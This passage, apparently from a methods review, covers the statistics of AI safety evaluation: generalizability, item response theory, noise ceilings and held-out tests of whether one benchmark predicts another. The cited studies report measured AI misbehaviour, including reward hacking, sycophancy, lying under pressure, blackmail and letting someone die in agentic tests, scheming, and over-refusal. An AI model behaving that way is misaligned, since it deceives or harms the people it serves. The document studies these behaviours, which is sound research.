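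The test conditions also have to resemble the ones the tester cares about. Scores on sixteen single-question benchmarks may agree closely and still predict little about a model's behaviour in long conversations where it uses tools.

### Six models in four set-ups

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, applied this method to safety benchmarks. A scaffold is the software around a model that decides what the model sees and when to call it again. Gringras tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Mistral Large 2, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick in four set-ups:

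- a direct call to the model, with no scaffold
- ReAct, a loop in which the model reasons and can call simple tools before it answers
- a critic, in which a second copy of the model reviews the first answer and the first copy may revise it
- map-reduce, in which the model splits the task into sub-questions, answers them separately and combines the results

Gringras gave every model the same 2,617 prompts in each set-up. Some came from BBQ, which tests for social bias, and TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. Others were opinion questions that test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The rest were a mixture of XSTest and OR-Bench, which tests whether a model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Gringras collected 62,808 answers and analysed 60,112. The largest exclusion was 2,000 sycophancy answers from the wrong version of Gemini.

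That exclusion left Gemini without a sycophancy score, so Gringras calculated the coefficient from the other five models. It was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. The interaction between model and benchmark accounted for 58.8% of the random variance. The published model variance implies that the models' general levels had a standard deviation of about 2.6 percentage points, while the choice of benchmarks and scaffolds added an error of about 4.5 points to each model's average.

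With an interval this wide, an overall safety score could be nearly useless or reliable enough for most decisions, so the interval doesn't show that overall scores are unreliable. Gringras makes the narrower claim that the data can't support using such a score in deployment decisions, which is right. Anyone who publishes an overall score based on a few benchmarks needs separate evidence that the ranking would hold with different benchmarks.

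Even the interval's endpoints are rough. Gringras calculated them by drawing five models at random from the original five, with repeats allowed, 10,000 times and recalculating the coefficient for each draw. A typical draw contains only three or four different models, and there are 126 possible combinations. Every draw also used the same four benchmarks, so the interval doesn't include uncertainty about how the models would compare on other benchmarks.

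The estimate changes a lot with small changes to the data. Without the sycophancy benchmark, it rises to 0.58. A method that can handle the gap in Gemini's data, and so keeps all six models, gives 0.37. Before the exclusions, the coefficient was 0.00, and Gringras concluded from this in the March 2026 version of the paper that safety rankings "reverse completely across benchmarks". The later figure of 0.251 doesn't support such a strong claim. Gringras also projects that eight scaffolds and twelve benchmarks would give 0.51, but the projection relies on the same five models.

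The effects of the scaffolds are much better measured, because each comparison uses thousands of answers. These are the changes in the share of safe answers compared with a direct call, in percentage points:

| Benchmark | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 0 | −8 | −8 |
| Sycophancy | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| TruthfulQA | +1 | +4 | −19 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5 | 0 | +7 |

ReAct and the critic each lower the score by an average of 0.8 points across the benchmarks, which is within the 2-point margin that Gringras treats as practically equivalent. But the critic's average combines a sizeable loss on BBQ with gains elsewhere. A developer who adds a critic to a product can't rely on the average and needs to know which of the benchmarks resembles what the product's users will do.

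### Format and wording

Part of the loss under map-reduce comes from the question format. Most of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, but the model usually receives the sub-questions without the answer options. In the March version, Gringras reported that including the options in every sub-question recovered between 40% and 89% of the loss.

In a separate comparison, Gringras asked the models the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form, and scores differed by 5 to 20 percentage points. The models' ranking also changed, with GPT-5.2 scoring highest on sycophancy in the multiple-choice form and Opus 4.6 in the open-ended one. Some of the difference may come from the scoring, since a program can check a multiple-choice answer against a key while an open-ended answer needs a grader. Gringras acknowledges this and says blinded human scoring would be a stronger check.

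Smaller changes in wording may matter much less. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) compared answers to the same questions under 12 prompt templates, and the results barely varied when people judged whether the answers were correct. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) uses generalizability theory to study three families of prompting strategy, and also attributes little of the variance to the prompt. But the questions in *Flaw or Artifact?* tested knowledge and reasoning, where the right answer doesn't depend on how the question is phrased. The success of harmful requests phrased in the past tense suggests that refusals could depend more on wording.

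### When the question determines the preference

Researchers who study AI welfare ask models what they prefer, and their published findings disagree. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, tested how much of this disagreement could come from the way they ask. Hung asked eight models about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown, human oversight and losing memory between conversations. The study used five instruments (prompt formats for eliciting a preference) and ran each combination five times.

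In two of the tests, the model chooses between outcomes or predicts its own choice. In another two, the model can collect points that come with a rising penalty, described in numbers or in words, and the test records when it stops. In the fifth, the model gives an exchange rate between outcomes.

Hung measured each model's profile, which is how the model orders the 15 outcomes. The model-specific variance in these profiles had two components, 0.028 that was stable across instruments and 0.196 that changed with the instrument. The second component was 87.6% of the model-specific variance.

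Noise alone would make scores appear to depend somewhat on the instrument. To find out how much, Hung simulated 200 studies of the same size in which all five instruments measured the same underlying preferences. The instrument's share averaged 28% and exceeded 36.5% in one study in twenty. The share in the real data was far higher, and it stayed between 78% and 93% when Hung removed any one instrument, any one model, or four outcomes that didn't fit one of the scales.

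The coefficient for a model's profile was 0.348 with five instruments and five runs of each, and 0.051 with one instrument and one run. Reaching 0.80 would take about 38 instruments at five runs each. Adding runs would barely help, since Hung's components imply that unlimited runs of the same five instruments would raise the coefficient only to about 0.42.

The projection assumes that new instruments would differ from one another as much as the existing five do. Some of those five are near-duplicates. Averaged over the models, the outcome rankings from forced choices and from the models' predictions of their own choices had a correlation of 0.99. The forced choices correlated at only 0.01 with the point-collecting task that used numbers. A researcher could therefore raise the coefficient by adding near-copies of one instrument without learning whether the preference also appears with a different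 kind of question.

The results also varied by outcome. The coefficient was 0.894 for preferences about human oversight and 0.305 for preferences about shutdown. For four outcomes, including the deletion of a model's weights, the estimated model variance was negative and Hung set it to zero. Each estimate used five models, so the highest of the 15 coefficients is probably partly due to luck.

Hung dropped three of the eight models because too many of their answers were missing or unusable. One was Claude, which refused 18.4% of the scored questions. Because Hung put each model's scores from each instrument on a common scale, the study can't show whether one model is more accepting than another overall. It gives strong evidence that the five remaining models' profiles depend on the instrument, but the exact percentage may not carry over to other models, let alone to safety benchmarks.

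### Which prompts carry the information

Sometimes the coefficient is low because the models barely differ. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior*, the raters agreed well, but the one safety dimension had a coefficient of 0.60 because nearly all the models scored close to the maximum. A tester then needs prompts on which the models score differently.

*Item response theory* describes each prompt, or item, separately. It assumes that a model has a *latent trait*, a level of safety that nobody observes directly and that shows up only in its answers. In the most common version, the probability that model $m$ answers item $j$ safely is

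$$P(x_{mj}=1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_m-b_j)}}$$

where $\theta_m$ is the model's latent trait. The item's *difficulty*, $b_j$, is the level at which a model has an even chance of answering safely. Its *discrimination*, $a_j$, is how sharply the probability rises around that level. The tester estimates all three from a table of which models passed which items.

For example, two models with traits of −1 and 1 might each answer two items of difficulty 0. On an item with a discrimination of 0.5, the models answer safely 38% and 62% of the time, so a single answer is weak evidence of which model gave it. With a discrimination of 3, the figures are 5% and 95%.

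The *Fisher information*, $a_j^2 P(1-P)$, measures how much an item narrows down the trait. For a model with a trait of 0, the sharper item provides 36 times as much information as the blunter one. For a model with a trait of 2, the sharper item provides almost no information, because the model almost always passes it. An *adaptive test* therefore chooses the most informative item for the current estimate of the trait, records the answer, updates the estimate and repeats.

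Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted this model to answers from 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items. They first asked whether the benchmarks measure one thing. Among the 134 models with complete scores, a single factor explained 47% of the variance in the models' estimated traits, and three explained 77%.

The factors were named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Two benchmarks of harmful requests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, ranked the models similarly, with a correlation of 0.89. Both had a strong negative correlation with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards models for answering harmless requests that look harmful. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness.

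This is one explanation for the kind of model-by-benchmark interaction that Gringras found. If benchmarks reward opposite behaviours, models' rankings will change from one benchmark to the next, and a model's average score will depend on how many benchmarks of each kind the tester happened to include. The number of factors is less certain. One of the statistical checks favoured two factors instead of three, and Rivera and colleagues say they can't cleanly decide between the two options.

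Rivera and colleagues also collected only one answer per model and item, which can hide a shared pattern. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) studied 53 model configurations and found that the strongest dimension accounted for just 24% of the variance when each prompt had one answer, because individual answers flipped between safe and unsafe. Rivera and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which reduces such flipping.

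### Short tests

About ten adaptively chosen items predicted a held-out model's full score on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench or OR-Bench-Hard with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items. Model rankings based on the adaptively chosen items had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.94 with the full-test rankings, at 1% to 3% of the usual cost. The advantage of adaptive selection shrinks as the number of selected items grows. With 50 items, random selection predicted the full score at least as well as adaptive selection on five of the eight benchmarks.

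*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports similar savings on six benchmarks. The researchers also argue that the latent trait can separate models whose scores are bunched near the top. On one benchmark of 1,000 prompts, 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95, and models that scored 0.957 and 0.999 were nearly five units apart on the latent scale. But the raw scores already separate those models clearly, since they correspond to about 43 unsafe replies and one. Scores of 0.998 and 0.999 differ by a single reply, and no method can rank models reliably on that basis.

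Rivera and colleagues say that a short test which reproduces a benchmark doesn't show that the benchmark predicts safety in deployment. If the full benchmark is only weakly related to behaviour in real use, the ten items will predict that behaviour just as poorly, though with less testing. The items may also stop being informative for future models, which could fail in ways that current ones don't.

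Choosing the most informative test items can remove evidence about deployment. Rivera and colleagues dropped every item on which all the models got the same result, because those items can't distinguish between models. But a prompt that every model fails could account for a large share of the harm in real use if users send it often. An adaptive test also concentrates on prompts that a model has about an even chance of failing, while most real requests are far less likely to make it fail.

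These estimates are also too imprecise to predict rare behaviour. One of Rivera and colleagues' 25-item tests estimated TruthfulQA scores with a typical error of 0.052, or about 5 percentage points. That is accurate enough to tell a strong model from a weak one. But an error of that size is equivalent to about 5,000 cases per 100,000 replies, while OpenAI measured GPT-5.4 lying about tools in about 207 per 100,000.

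## Noise ceilings and how to compute them

The noise ceiling is the highest score that a perfect predictor could reach. It helps to show whether a forecast that correlates at 0.60 with measured failure rates is a mediocre forecast of precise measurements or an excellent forecast of noisy ones.

### The procedure

Suppose a tester wants to predict which of 200 prompts make a model fail most often. They can estimate the noise ceiling in five steps.

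1. Repeat the measurement, for example by asking the model each prompt 20 times.
2. Split the repeats at random into two halves of ten, and calculate each prompt's failure rate in each half.
3. Correlate the two lists of failure rates. Suppose the correlation, $r$, is 0.73.
4. Apply the *Spearman–Brown formula*, $R = 2r/(1+r)$. Here it gives 1.46 ÷ 1.73, or 0.84, which is the reliability of the rates from all 20 answers.
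5. Take the square root of the reliability. The noise ceiling is 0.92.

If the noise ceiling is 0.92, a forecast with a correlation of 0.60 reaches 65% of it (0.60 ÷ 0.92). Squaring the forecast's correlation gives the share of variance in the measured rates that it explains, which is 36%. Only 84% of the variance is explainable, so the forecast explains about 43% of what it could (0.36 ÷ 0.84). Of the total variance, another 16% is noise, and the remaining 48% is real variation that a better forecast could explain.

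A single random split can give a result that is too high or too low by chance, so the tester should use many. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, recommend averaging the results of step 4 over the splits before taking the square root.

### Why the limit is a square root

Write each measured rate as $y = t + e$, where $t$ is the true rate and $e$ is noise that is unrelated to $t$ and to anything the forecaster knows. The reliability is the true share of the variance, $R = \sigma_t^2/(\sigma_t^2+\sigma_e^2)$. For any forecast $g$, the noise adds nothing to the covariance with $y$ but does increase the spread of $y$, so

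$$\mathrm{Corr}(g,y) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(g,t)}{\sigma_g\,\sigma_y} = \mathrm{Corr}(g,t)\,\frac{\sigma_t}{\sigma_y} = \mathrm{Corr}(g,t)\,\sqrt{R}$$

A perfect forecast has a correlation of 1 with the true rates, so its correlation with the measured rates is $\sqrt{R}$. No forecast can do better on average.

Two repeats of the whole measurement have a correlation of $R$, because both contain noise. In the example, two sets of 20 answers would correlate at 0.84 with each other, while the true rates would correlate at 0.92 with either set.

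The tester needs the Spearman–Brown formula because each half contains only 10 of the 20 answers. If the noise variance is $v$ with all 20 answers, it is $2v$ with 10, so the correlation between halves is $r = \sigma_t^2/(\sigma_t^2+2v)$. Substituting this into $2r/(1+r)$ gives $\sigma_t^2/(\sigma_t^2+v)$, which is the reliability of the full set.

Researchers sometimes forget to take the square root of the reliability when they compute a noise ceiling. *BrainVista* (2026), which predicts brain scans, converts a split-half correlation of 0.243 on one dataset into a reliability of 0.391. It divides its model's correlation of 0.209 by that reliability and reports that the model captures 53.5% of the "reliable response structure". But the ceiling for a correlation is the square root of 0.391, or 0.625, so the model's correlation is 33% of the ceiling.

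Another mistake is to treat a ratio of correlations as a share of variance. *TRIBE* (2025), also on brain scans, calculates its noise ceiling correctly and finds that its model's correlation is 0.54 of that ceiling. It then describes this as 54% of the explainable variance, but the share of variance is the square of the ratio, about 29%.

### Two noisy measurements

A tester who uses one benchmark to predict another has noise on both sides. If the true values have a correlation of $\rho$, and the two measurements have reliabilities $R_1$ and $R_2$, the observed correlation is

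$$r_{\text{observed}} = \rho\,\sqrt{R_1 R_2}$$

Statisticians call this shrinkage *attenuation*. With reliabilities of 0.84 and 0.60, two benchmarks that measured the same thing would correlate at only 0.71. Dividing the observed correlation by $\sqrt{R_1R_2}$ estimates $\rho$, but the estimate is unstable when either reliability is low, and it can exceed 1.

Which correction to use depends on the question. Correcting only for noise in the second benchmark estimates how well the first benchmark's actual scores predict the second, because noise in the first makes the forecast itself less accurate and should still count against it. Correcting for noise in both benchmarks estimates how closely the underlying properties are related.

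### Ceilings for human ratings

When the repeats are ratings by different people, researchers often estimate reliability with an *intraclass correlation*, which compares the variation between items with the variation between raters of the same item. In *SCRIBE* (2026), a study of meaning in language, the ceilings from this method were within 0.005 of those from the split-half method. For the average ratings in that study to reach a reliability of 0.90, each item would need about 14 raters when the items appeared out of context, and 25 to 29 when they appeared in context.

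*How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) calculates a second ceiling by correlating each rater with the others, which measures how well a typical person does. A language-model grader that reaches this ceiling may still score well below the square-root ceiling, the limit for a grader that always gives the true average opinion. Observed scores can occasionally exceed either ceiling because the scores and ceilings both come from a limited sample.

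### Ceilings for rates

For misbehaviour rates, the tester can simulate the repeats. If replies are independent, the number of failures among $n$ replies follows a binomial distribution, so the noise depends only on $n$ and the true rate. A *parametric bootstrap* uses this to ask how well a perfect predictor would score:

1. Choose a plausible true rate for each kind of prompt, based on the measured rates.
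2. Draw a random number of failures for each kind from the binomial distribution, using the real number of replies.
3. Correlate the simulated rates with the true rates chosen in step 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few thousand times and average the correlations.

The choice in step 1 can change the estimated ceiling a lot. Suppose the true rates for a large number of prompt types average 0.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points, and the tester has 1,000 replies of each type. The noise has a standard deviation of about 0.14 points, the reliability is 0.11 and the true ceiling is 0.33. The measured rates include the noise, so they are much more spread out than the true ones. If the tester treats them as the true rates, the bootstrap gives a ceiling of about 0.73. To avoid this, the tester has to shrink the measured rates towards their average before running the bootstrap, so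 that their spread matches the estimated spread of the true rates.

Rare behaviours have low ceilings unless the sample is very large. If all the rates in this example were ten times higher, with an average of 2% and a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, the ceiling with the same 1,000 replies would be 0.75. Clustered replies also lower the ceiling.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested forecasts of models' behaviour and estimated the ceilings with a parametric bootstrap. They dropped six combinations of model and evaluation because their reliability was below 0.5. The ceilings for those six were between 0.50 and 0.70. They dropped nine more because the model never misbehaved, which left no differences to predict.

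### Two uses on language models

The two studies below use noise ceilings in detail, but both concern capability, not safety.

In *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, Duan (2026) asked whether anyone could predict which maths problems a model would get better at after reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct answers. As repeats, Duan used independent training runs that different groups had carried out on the same starting model, with five runs for one small model and eight for another. Duan looked at problems that the starting model solved at most about 10% of the time.

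The runs largely agreed on which problems improved, with ceilings of 0.89 and 0.90 for the two models. The best predictions made before training, which included the starting model's success rate and a larger model's, captured only 30% and 24% of the explainable variance. Without the ceilings, a reader might have concluded that improvement was mostly random.

Those ceilings are probably too high. Duan calculated each improvement by subtracting the starting model's success rate, and every run used the same estimate of that rate. If the estimate was too low for some problem, every run appeared to improve on that problem. When Duan used separate estimates for the two halves, the ceilings fell to 0.80 and 0.84. For the first model, this reduces the explainable share of the variance from 79% to 64%. Some of the fall may be due to added noise, since at least one of the separate estimates came from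 fewer answers.

In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) placed long strings of made-up words before benchmark questions and measured how each model's accuracy changed on each question. They collected 20 answers per question with the made-up words and 20 without. GPT-5.5's overall accuracy changed by at most 0.9 percentage points on any of the four benchmarks, but for many models some questions became much harder and others easier.

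To check whether such changes could be noise, they split the answers in half and calculated each question's change once from each half. On MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge and reasoning benchmark, the correlation between the halves averaged 0.73 across eight models, which is the figure used in the worked example above. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, it averaged 0.50, which implies a reliability of about 0.67.

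They also used reliability to check whether noise could explain a correlation of zero. On MMLU-Pro, the questions that changed for one model were unrelated to those that changed for another, with an average correlation of 0.00. Reliability was at least 0.75 for every model, so a true correlation of 0.30 would have appeared as at least 0.22. Noise therefore can't explain the lack of a relationship.

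### Noise that the repeats do not vary

Like a generalizability coefficient, a ceiling covers only what the tester varied. In the same study, GPT-5.4 had a split-half correlation of 0.73 on MMLU-Pro with the made-up words, which gives a ceiling of 0.92. But when Zhang and colleagues replaced the made-up words with random web pages, random tokens or earlier questions and answers, the changes on individual questions had an average correlation of only 0.37 between types of context. The high ceiling applied to repeating the original experiment and did not mean that results with made-up words would closely predict results with web pages.

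The two starting models in Duan's study are another reason for caution. Each had a ceiling of about 0.9 for its own runs, but the problems on which one improved correlated at only 0.25 with those on which the other improved.

A safety tester therefore has to choose repeats that vary whatever will vary in use:

| What the tester repeats | Noise in the ceiling | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The same prompts, asked again | Random word choice | Choice of prompts, graders, users, time |
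| New prompts of the same kinds | Word choice and prompts | Graders, users, time |
| New prompts with different graders | Word choice, prompts and disagreement between graders | Errors the graders share, users, time |
| Real conversations from different weeks | Word choice, prompts and changes in use | Errors the grader repeats, changes beyond those weeks |

Repeating one set of prompts on one day gives no information about new users or later weeks. A forecaster who falls short of a noise ceiling computed this way may have made no mistake, because the shortfall may come from changes in use that nobody could have foreseen.

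Even with suitable repeats, the ceiling is the score expected of a forecaster who knows the true rates exactly. The best score a forecaster can expect from the available information $X$ is lower, because the irreducible term in the error equation includes both measurement noise and real variation that $X$ doesn't determine. A correlation, like a ranking, also doesn't measure the overall level of the rates.

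### When the usual estimates are too low

Maier and colleagues examined the common ways of estimating a noise ceiling, which were developed for brain recordings. They derived formulas for four estimators, checked them on simulated data, and compared them with estimates from real recordings. They found that the estimators underestimate the ceiling in some settings.

Two of the estimators apply to averages over repeats. One is the split-half method. The other takes the variance between repeats of the same item, divides it by the number of repeats to get the noise in the average, and subtracts this from the variance of the averages. Both are accurate when every repeat measures the same thing under the same conditions, apart from errors due to short recordings. (The split-half method also needs an even number of repeats with equal noise.)

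Both methods underestimate the ceiling when the repeats differ for reasons other than noise, as when 16 people watch the same television episode. A model fitted to each person could predict some of the differences between them, but both methods treat all of those differences as noise. The underestimate shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of repeats.

In an invented example, a tester has noise-free failure rates for several kinds of request in each of four weeks and wants to predict the four-week averages. The rates differ between weeks because users asked for different things, and this weekly variation is 0.6 times the variance of the averages. A forecaster who knew what users had asked could predict the averages exactly, so the true ceiling is 1. The usual estimate of the ceiling would be 0.89, or 0.98 with 16 weeks and the same proportions.

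Whether this is a mistake depends on what the forecaster knows. If the forecaster is predicting a future week and nobody knows what users will ask, the differences between weeks are noise. Similarly, Duan was right to treat differences between training runs as noise when asking what a new run would improve.

Noise that the repeats share instead makes the ceiling too high, as with the shared success rate in Duan's study. In a safety test, a grader that wrongly flags the same harmless replies every time would have this effect. Estimates for weak signals can also be too high on average, because researchers set negative values to zero but keep the values that chance has made too large.

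Maier and colleagues recommend reporting a range when a tester can establish only a lower bound on the ceiling. If 0.92 were such a bound, a forecast with a correlation of 0.60 would have reached between 60% and 65% of the true ceiling. They tested the estimators only on brain recordings, so it is still unknown how much the repeats of a language-model evaluation differ in this way.

### A reliable questionnaire that does not predict behaviour

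A prediction can be poor even when the noise ceiling is high, and in that case noise isn't the explanation. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave 25 language models a questionnaire about how they behave, including whether they refuse too much or add unnecessary disclaimers. Each model answered 300 items 30 times, and Contreras used the answers to build scales for five traits.

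All five scales were highly reliable. Cronbach's alpha, which estimates reliability from how strongly a scale's items correlate, was at least 0.93 for each. Noise in the questionnaire would therefore reduce a correlation by less than 4%.

Contreras then collected 2,500 replies from the same models to ordinary user prompts, and 151 people rated a sample of them on the same traits. These ratings were noisier, with reliabilities of 0.31 to 0.62. That limits their correlation with the questionnaire to between about 0.55 and 0.78. The observed correlation averaged 0.09 across the five traits, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18.

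| Trait | Reliability of human ratings | Correlation with questionnaire | Corrected for noise in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Deference | 0.31 | −0.10 | −0.18 |
| Guardedness | 0.62 | −0.14 | −0.18 |
| Boldness | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Verbosity | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.71 |

Guardedness, which covers caution and refusals, is closest to a safety property. It also gives the clearest result, because people rated it most consistently. Its interval runs from −0.49 to 0.16, so even the upper end is only about a fifth of the ceiling. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it nearly two standard deviations more guarded than average.

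Verbosity is a partial exception. Its corrected correlation is high, at 0.71, but depends on a reliability of just 0.31, and the interval for the uncorrected correlation runs from −0.18 to 0.70. The verbosity scale also barely predicted how many words a model wrote, with a correlation of 0.12.

The questionnaire's responsiveness scale would have looked much better with language models as raters. It had a correlation of 0.53 with their ratings but only 0.18 with ratings by people. This difference is only suggestive ($p$ = 0.04), because the study covered 25 models and did not correct for multiple tests.

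The questionnaire included two kinds of item meant to measure the same tendencies: statements to agree or disagree with, and short scenarios with four possible responses. The models' rankings on the two kinds were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07. Comparing them would have exposed this problem without any behavioural data, but asking the same statements 30 times could not have.

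## Held-out tests of whether one evaluation predicts another

Contreras had to compare the questionnaire with behaviour to find out that one didn't predict the other. Any safety evaluation used to predict behaviour in other situations needs the same check. Researchers do this with a held-out test. They build or tune a predictor on some of the data, freeze it, and score it once on data they had set aside.

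Testers who score a predictor on the data used to choose it will overestimate its accuracy. Suppose a tester tries 20 useless predictors on ten kinds of request. By chance alone, the best of the 20 will typically have a correlation of about 0.6 with the measured failure rates. On ten held-out kinds of request, its expected correlation is zero. If the tester adjusts the predictor after seeing the held-out results, scoring it on them again will overestimate its accuracy too. Related prompts also have to be held out together, because a predictor tuned on one version of a prompt has in effect been tuned on the others.

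A tester can hold out four kinds of thing:

- **Items.** The tester tunes the predictor on some prompts from a benchmark and scores it on the rest. Success shows that the benchmark's prompts resemble one another, and little more.
- **Scenarios.** The behaviour stays the same but the situation changes. For example, the tester measures sycophancy in business advice and predicts it in medical advice.
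- **Behaviours.** The tester uses results on sycophancy and deception to predict sabotage.
- **Models.** The tester tunes the predictor on older models and scores it on a new one.

Before a release, the model and most of the conversations users will have with it are new, but the developer usually knows which behaviours to worry about. The design closest to deployment therefore holds out models and scenarios together, with the held-out models newer or more capable than the rest. To anticipate a problem that nobody has a test for, a developer needs to hold out behaviours as well. Even then, the predicted outcome is another test score unless the held-out data come from production traffic, which none of the three studies below used.

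### Asking a model what it would do

Blandfort and Pawar tried to predict how twelve model entries would behave in nine evaluations. Six entries were small or medium-sized models. The other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning before answering.

They divided each evaluation into conditions and measured how often each model showed the tested behaviour in each condition. In the sycophancy evaluation, each condition is an exam subject, and the rate is how often a model gives up a correct answer after the user disagrees. They scored each prediction method by the correlation between its predicted rates and the measured rates across conditions. The score therefore shows whether a method can be used to identify the conditions in which a model misbehaves most.

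They compared 15 methods, choosing each one's settings on a development set that used only the six smaller models. They wrote down 13 expected results before scoring the frozen methods once on the held-out conditions. The agentic misalignment evaluation had no development set, so they carried over settings from the other eight evaluations. They dropped combinations of model and evaluation that had too low a noise ceiling or no misbehaviour, which left 93.

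These are the correlations for four of the methods. In the last four evaluations, the model acts as an agent.

| Evaluation | Behaviour | Model's estimate from a description | Model's estimate from the exact items | Model's behaviour in new scenarios | Other models' measured rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Answering exam questions correctly | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| Reward hacking | Picking a wrong answer that earns more points | 0.02 | 0.29 | −0.15 | 0.89 |
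| Sycophancy | Giving up a correct answer | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| MASK | Lying under pressure | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| DiscrimEval | Deciding differently by demographic group | −0.11 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| PropensityBench | Using a forbidden tool under pressure | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| τ² transfer | Passing an airline customer to a human | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| τ² policy | Breaking the airline's booking policy | 0.01 | 0.11 | −0.05 | −0.09 |
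| Agentic misalignment | Blackmail, leaking secrets or letting someone die | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| Average | | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.53 |

Models' estimates of their own rates were almost no use when they were given only a description of the situation. On PropensityBench, every model gave the same denial in every condition. The average correlation between estimated and measured rates rose to 0.19 when models were given their own measured rates in other conditions, and to 0.24 when they were given the exact test items, which was typically 27% of the noise ceiling.

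The improvement came from seeing the items rather than from self-knowledge. When a model saw the same items and estimated the rate for "capable AI agents in general", the correlation was 0.28. Other models' estimates of their own rates gave a higher correlation, 0.35. The frontier models were no better than the smaller ones at estimating their own rates from a description, although the interval for the difference (−0.12 to 0.17) includes a modest advantage.

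For harmful behaviours, models' estimates of their own rates were 15 percentage points lower than their estimates for AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results. They also fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. This improved the models' predictions of that behaviour but also changed the behaviour itself, and the improvement did not carry over broadly to other evaluations.

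The best method predicted a model's rates by averaging the other models' measured rates in the same conditions, without using any information from the model itself. Its correlation of 0.53 was typically 69% of the ceiling. But it had an advantage over the other methods because it used other models' results on the held-out conditions themselves. It can help a developer predict how a new model will score on an existing test, but not how it will behave in a situation where nobody has measured any model.

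### How much of a behaviour is specific to the model

Blandfort and Pawar used the same average to estimate how much of the variation belongs to the individual model. If $r$ is the correlation between a model's rates and the other models' average, and $c$ is the noise ceiling, then

$$\text{model-specific share} = 1 - \left(\frac{r}{c}\right)^2$$

The squared ratio is the part of the explainable variance that the other models account for.

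The model-specific share was about 0.04 for exam questions, since models score low on largely the same subjects, and about 0.10 for reward hacking. It was 0.62 on PropensityBench, 0.69 for transfers to a human, 0.76 on DiscrimEval and about 0.97 for breaking airline policy. A developer who relied on earlier models' results would therefore predict a new model's exam performance well but its airline policy violations badly.

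The 0.97 is fragile because it rests on seven held-out tasks. Two unrelated lists of seven rates typically have a correlation of about 0.4, positive or negative, by chance. The other models' average had a correlation with policy violations of 0.32 on the development tasks and −0.09 on the held-out tasks. Blandfort and Pawar use the shares only to rank the evaluations, and note that the values depend on which models are in the pool.

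A large model-specific share means that other models' results leave much of the variation unexplained. A tester could still capture that variation by measuring the model itself in the right situations, so it isn't irreducible error.

### Why new scenarios predicted so little

The poor performance of new scenarios matters most for safety testing, because a safety evaluation is a set of scenarios used to predict behaviour in others. A language model wrote the new scenarios as 25 short scripts for each condition, working from an abstract description of it. The tested model played through each script twice, and a grader counted how often it showed the behaviour. This method was the most expensive, and its average correlation was 0.14.

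Sampling noise can't explain much of the shortfall. A rate of 30% measured from 50 exchanges has a standard error of 6.5 to 9 percentage points, depending on how similar the two runs of each script are. If the true rates had a standard deviation of 10 points across conditions, this noise would reduce the correlation by about a sixth to a quarter.

A better explanation is that the new scenarios left out whatever had caused the behaviour. On average, they produced rates 11 points too low. The clearest evidence comes from the agentic misalignment evaluation, in which a model reads a company's emails and can harm people to protect its goal. Scenarios written from only an abstract description had a correlation of 0.56, the best result of any method on that evaluation, but the correlation fell to 0.27 when the script writer had the real prompts as a guide. Blandfort and Pawar found that the script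 writer had copied the email inbox format but rarely recreated the pressure to do harm. Models behaved well in nearly all the imitations of the lethal scenario, although they misbehaved at rates of up to 85% in the real one.

Across exam subjects, a model's accuracy on newly written questions had a correlation of only 0.01 with its accuracy on the real ones. Other models' accuracy on the real questions was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.83. New questions about a subject may not be as difficult as the real ones, so using the real questions mattered far more than testing the same model.

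In the development data, showing the script writer some real items seemed to be a remedy, because it raised the correlation by 0.22. On the held-out conditions, the change was −0.01, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.09. Without the held-out test, the remedy would have seemed to work. The expectation that it would help was the only one of the 13 that failed outright.

The low correlation concerns only the conditions in which a given model misbehaves most. The study did not test whether two sets of scenarios rank models in the same order. New scenarios were better at predicting the level of the rates. Their predictions were off by 20 percentage points on average, a smaller error than Blandfort and Pawar report for any questioning method, and close to the 18 points from using the other models' average as the prediction. Errors of that size are still too large for any forecast in cases per 100,000.

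### Precursor tests as an early warning

Developers want some tests to give early warning of a danger. Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) checks whether two sets of Apollo's own tests gave such warning. Both concern scheming, in which a model deceives or subverts its developers or users to pursue a goal that conflicts with theirs.

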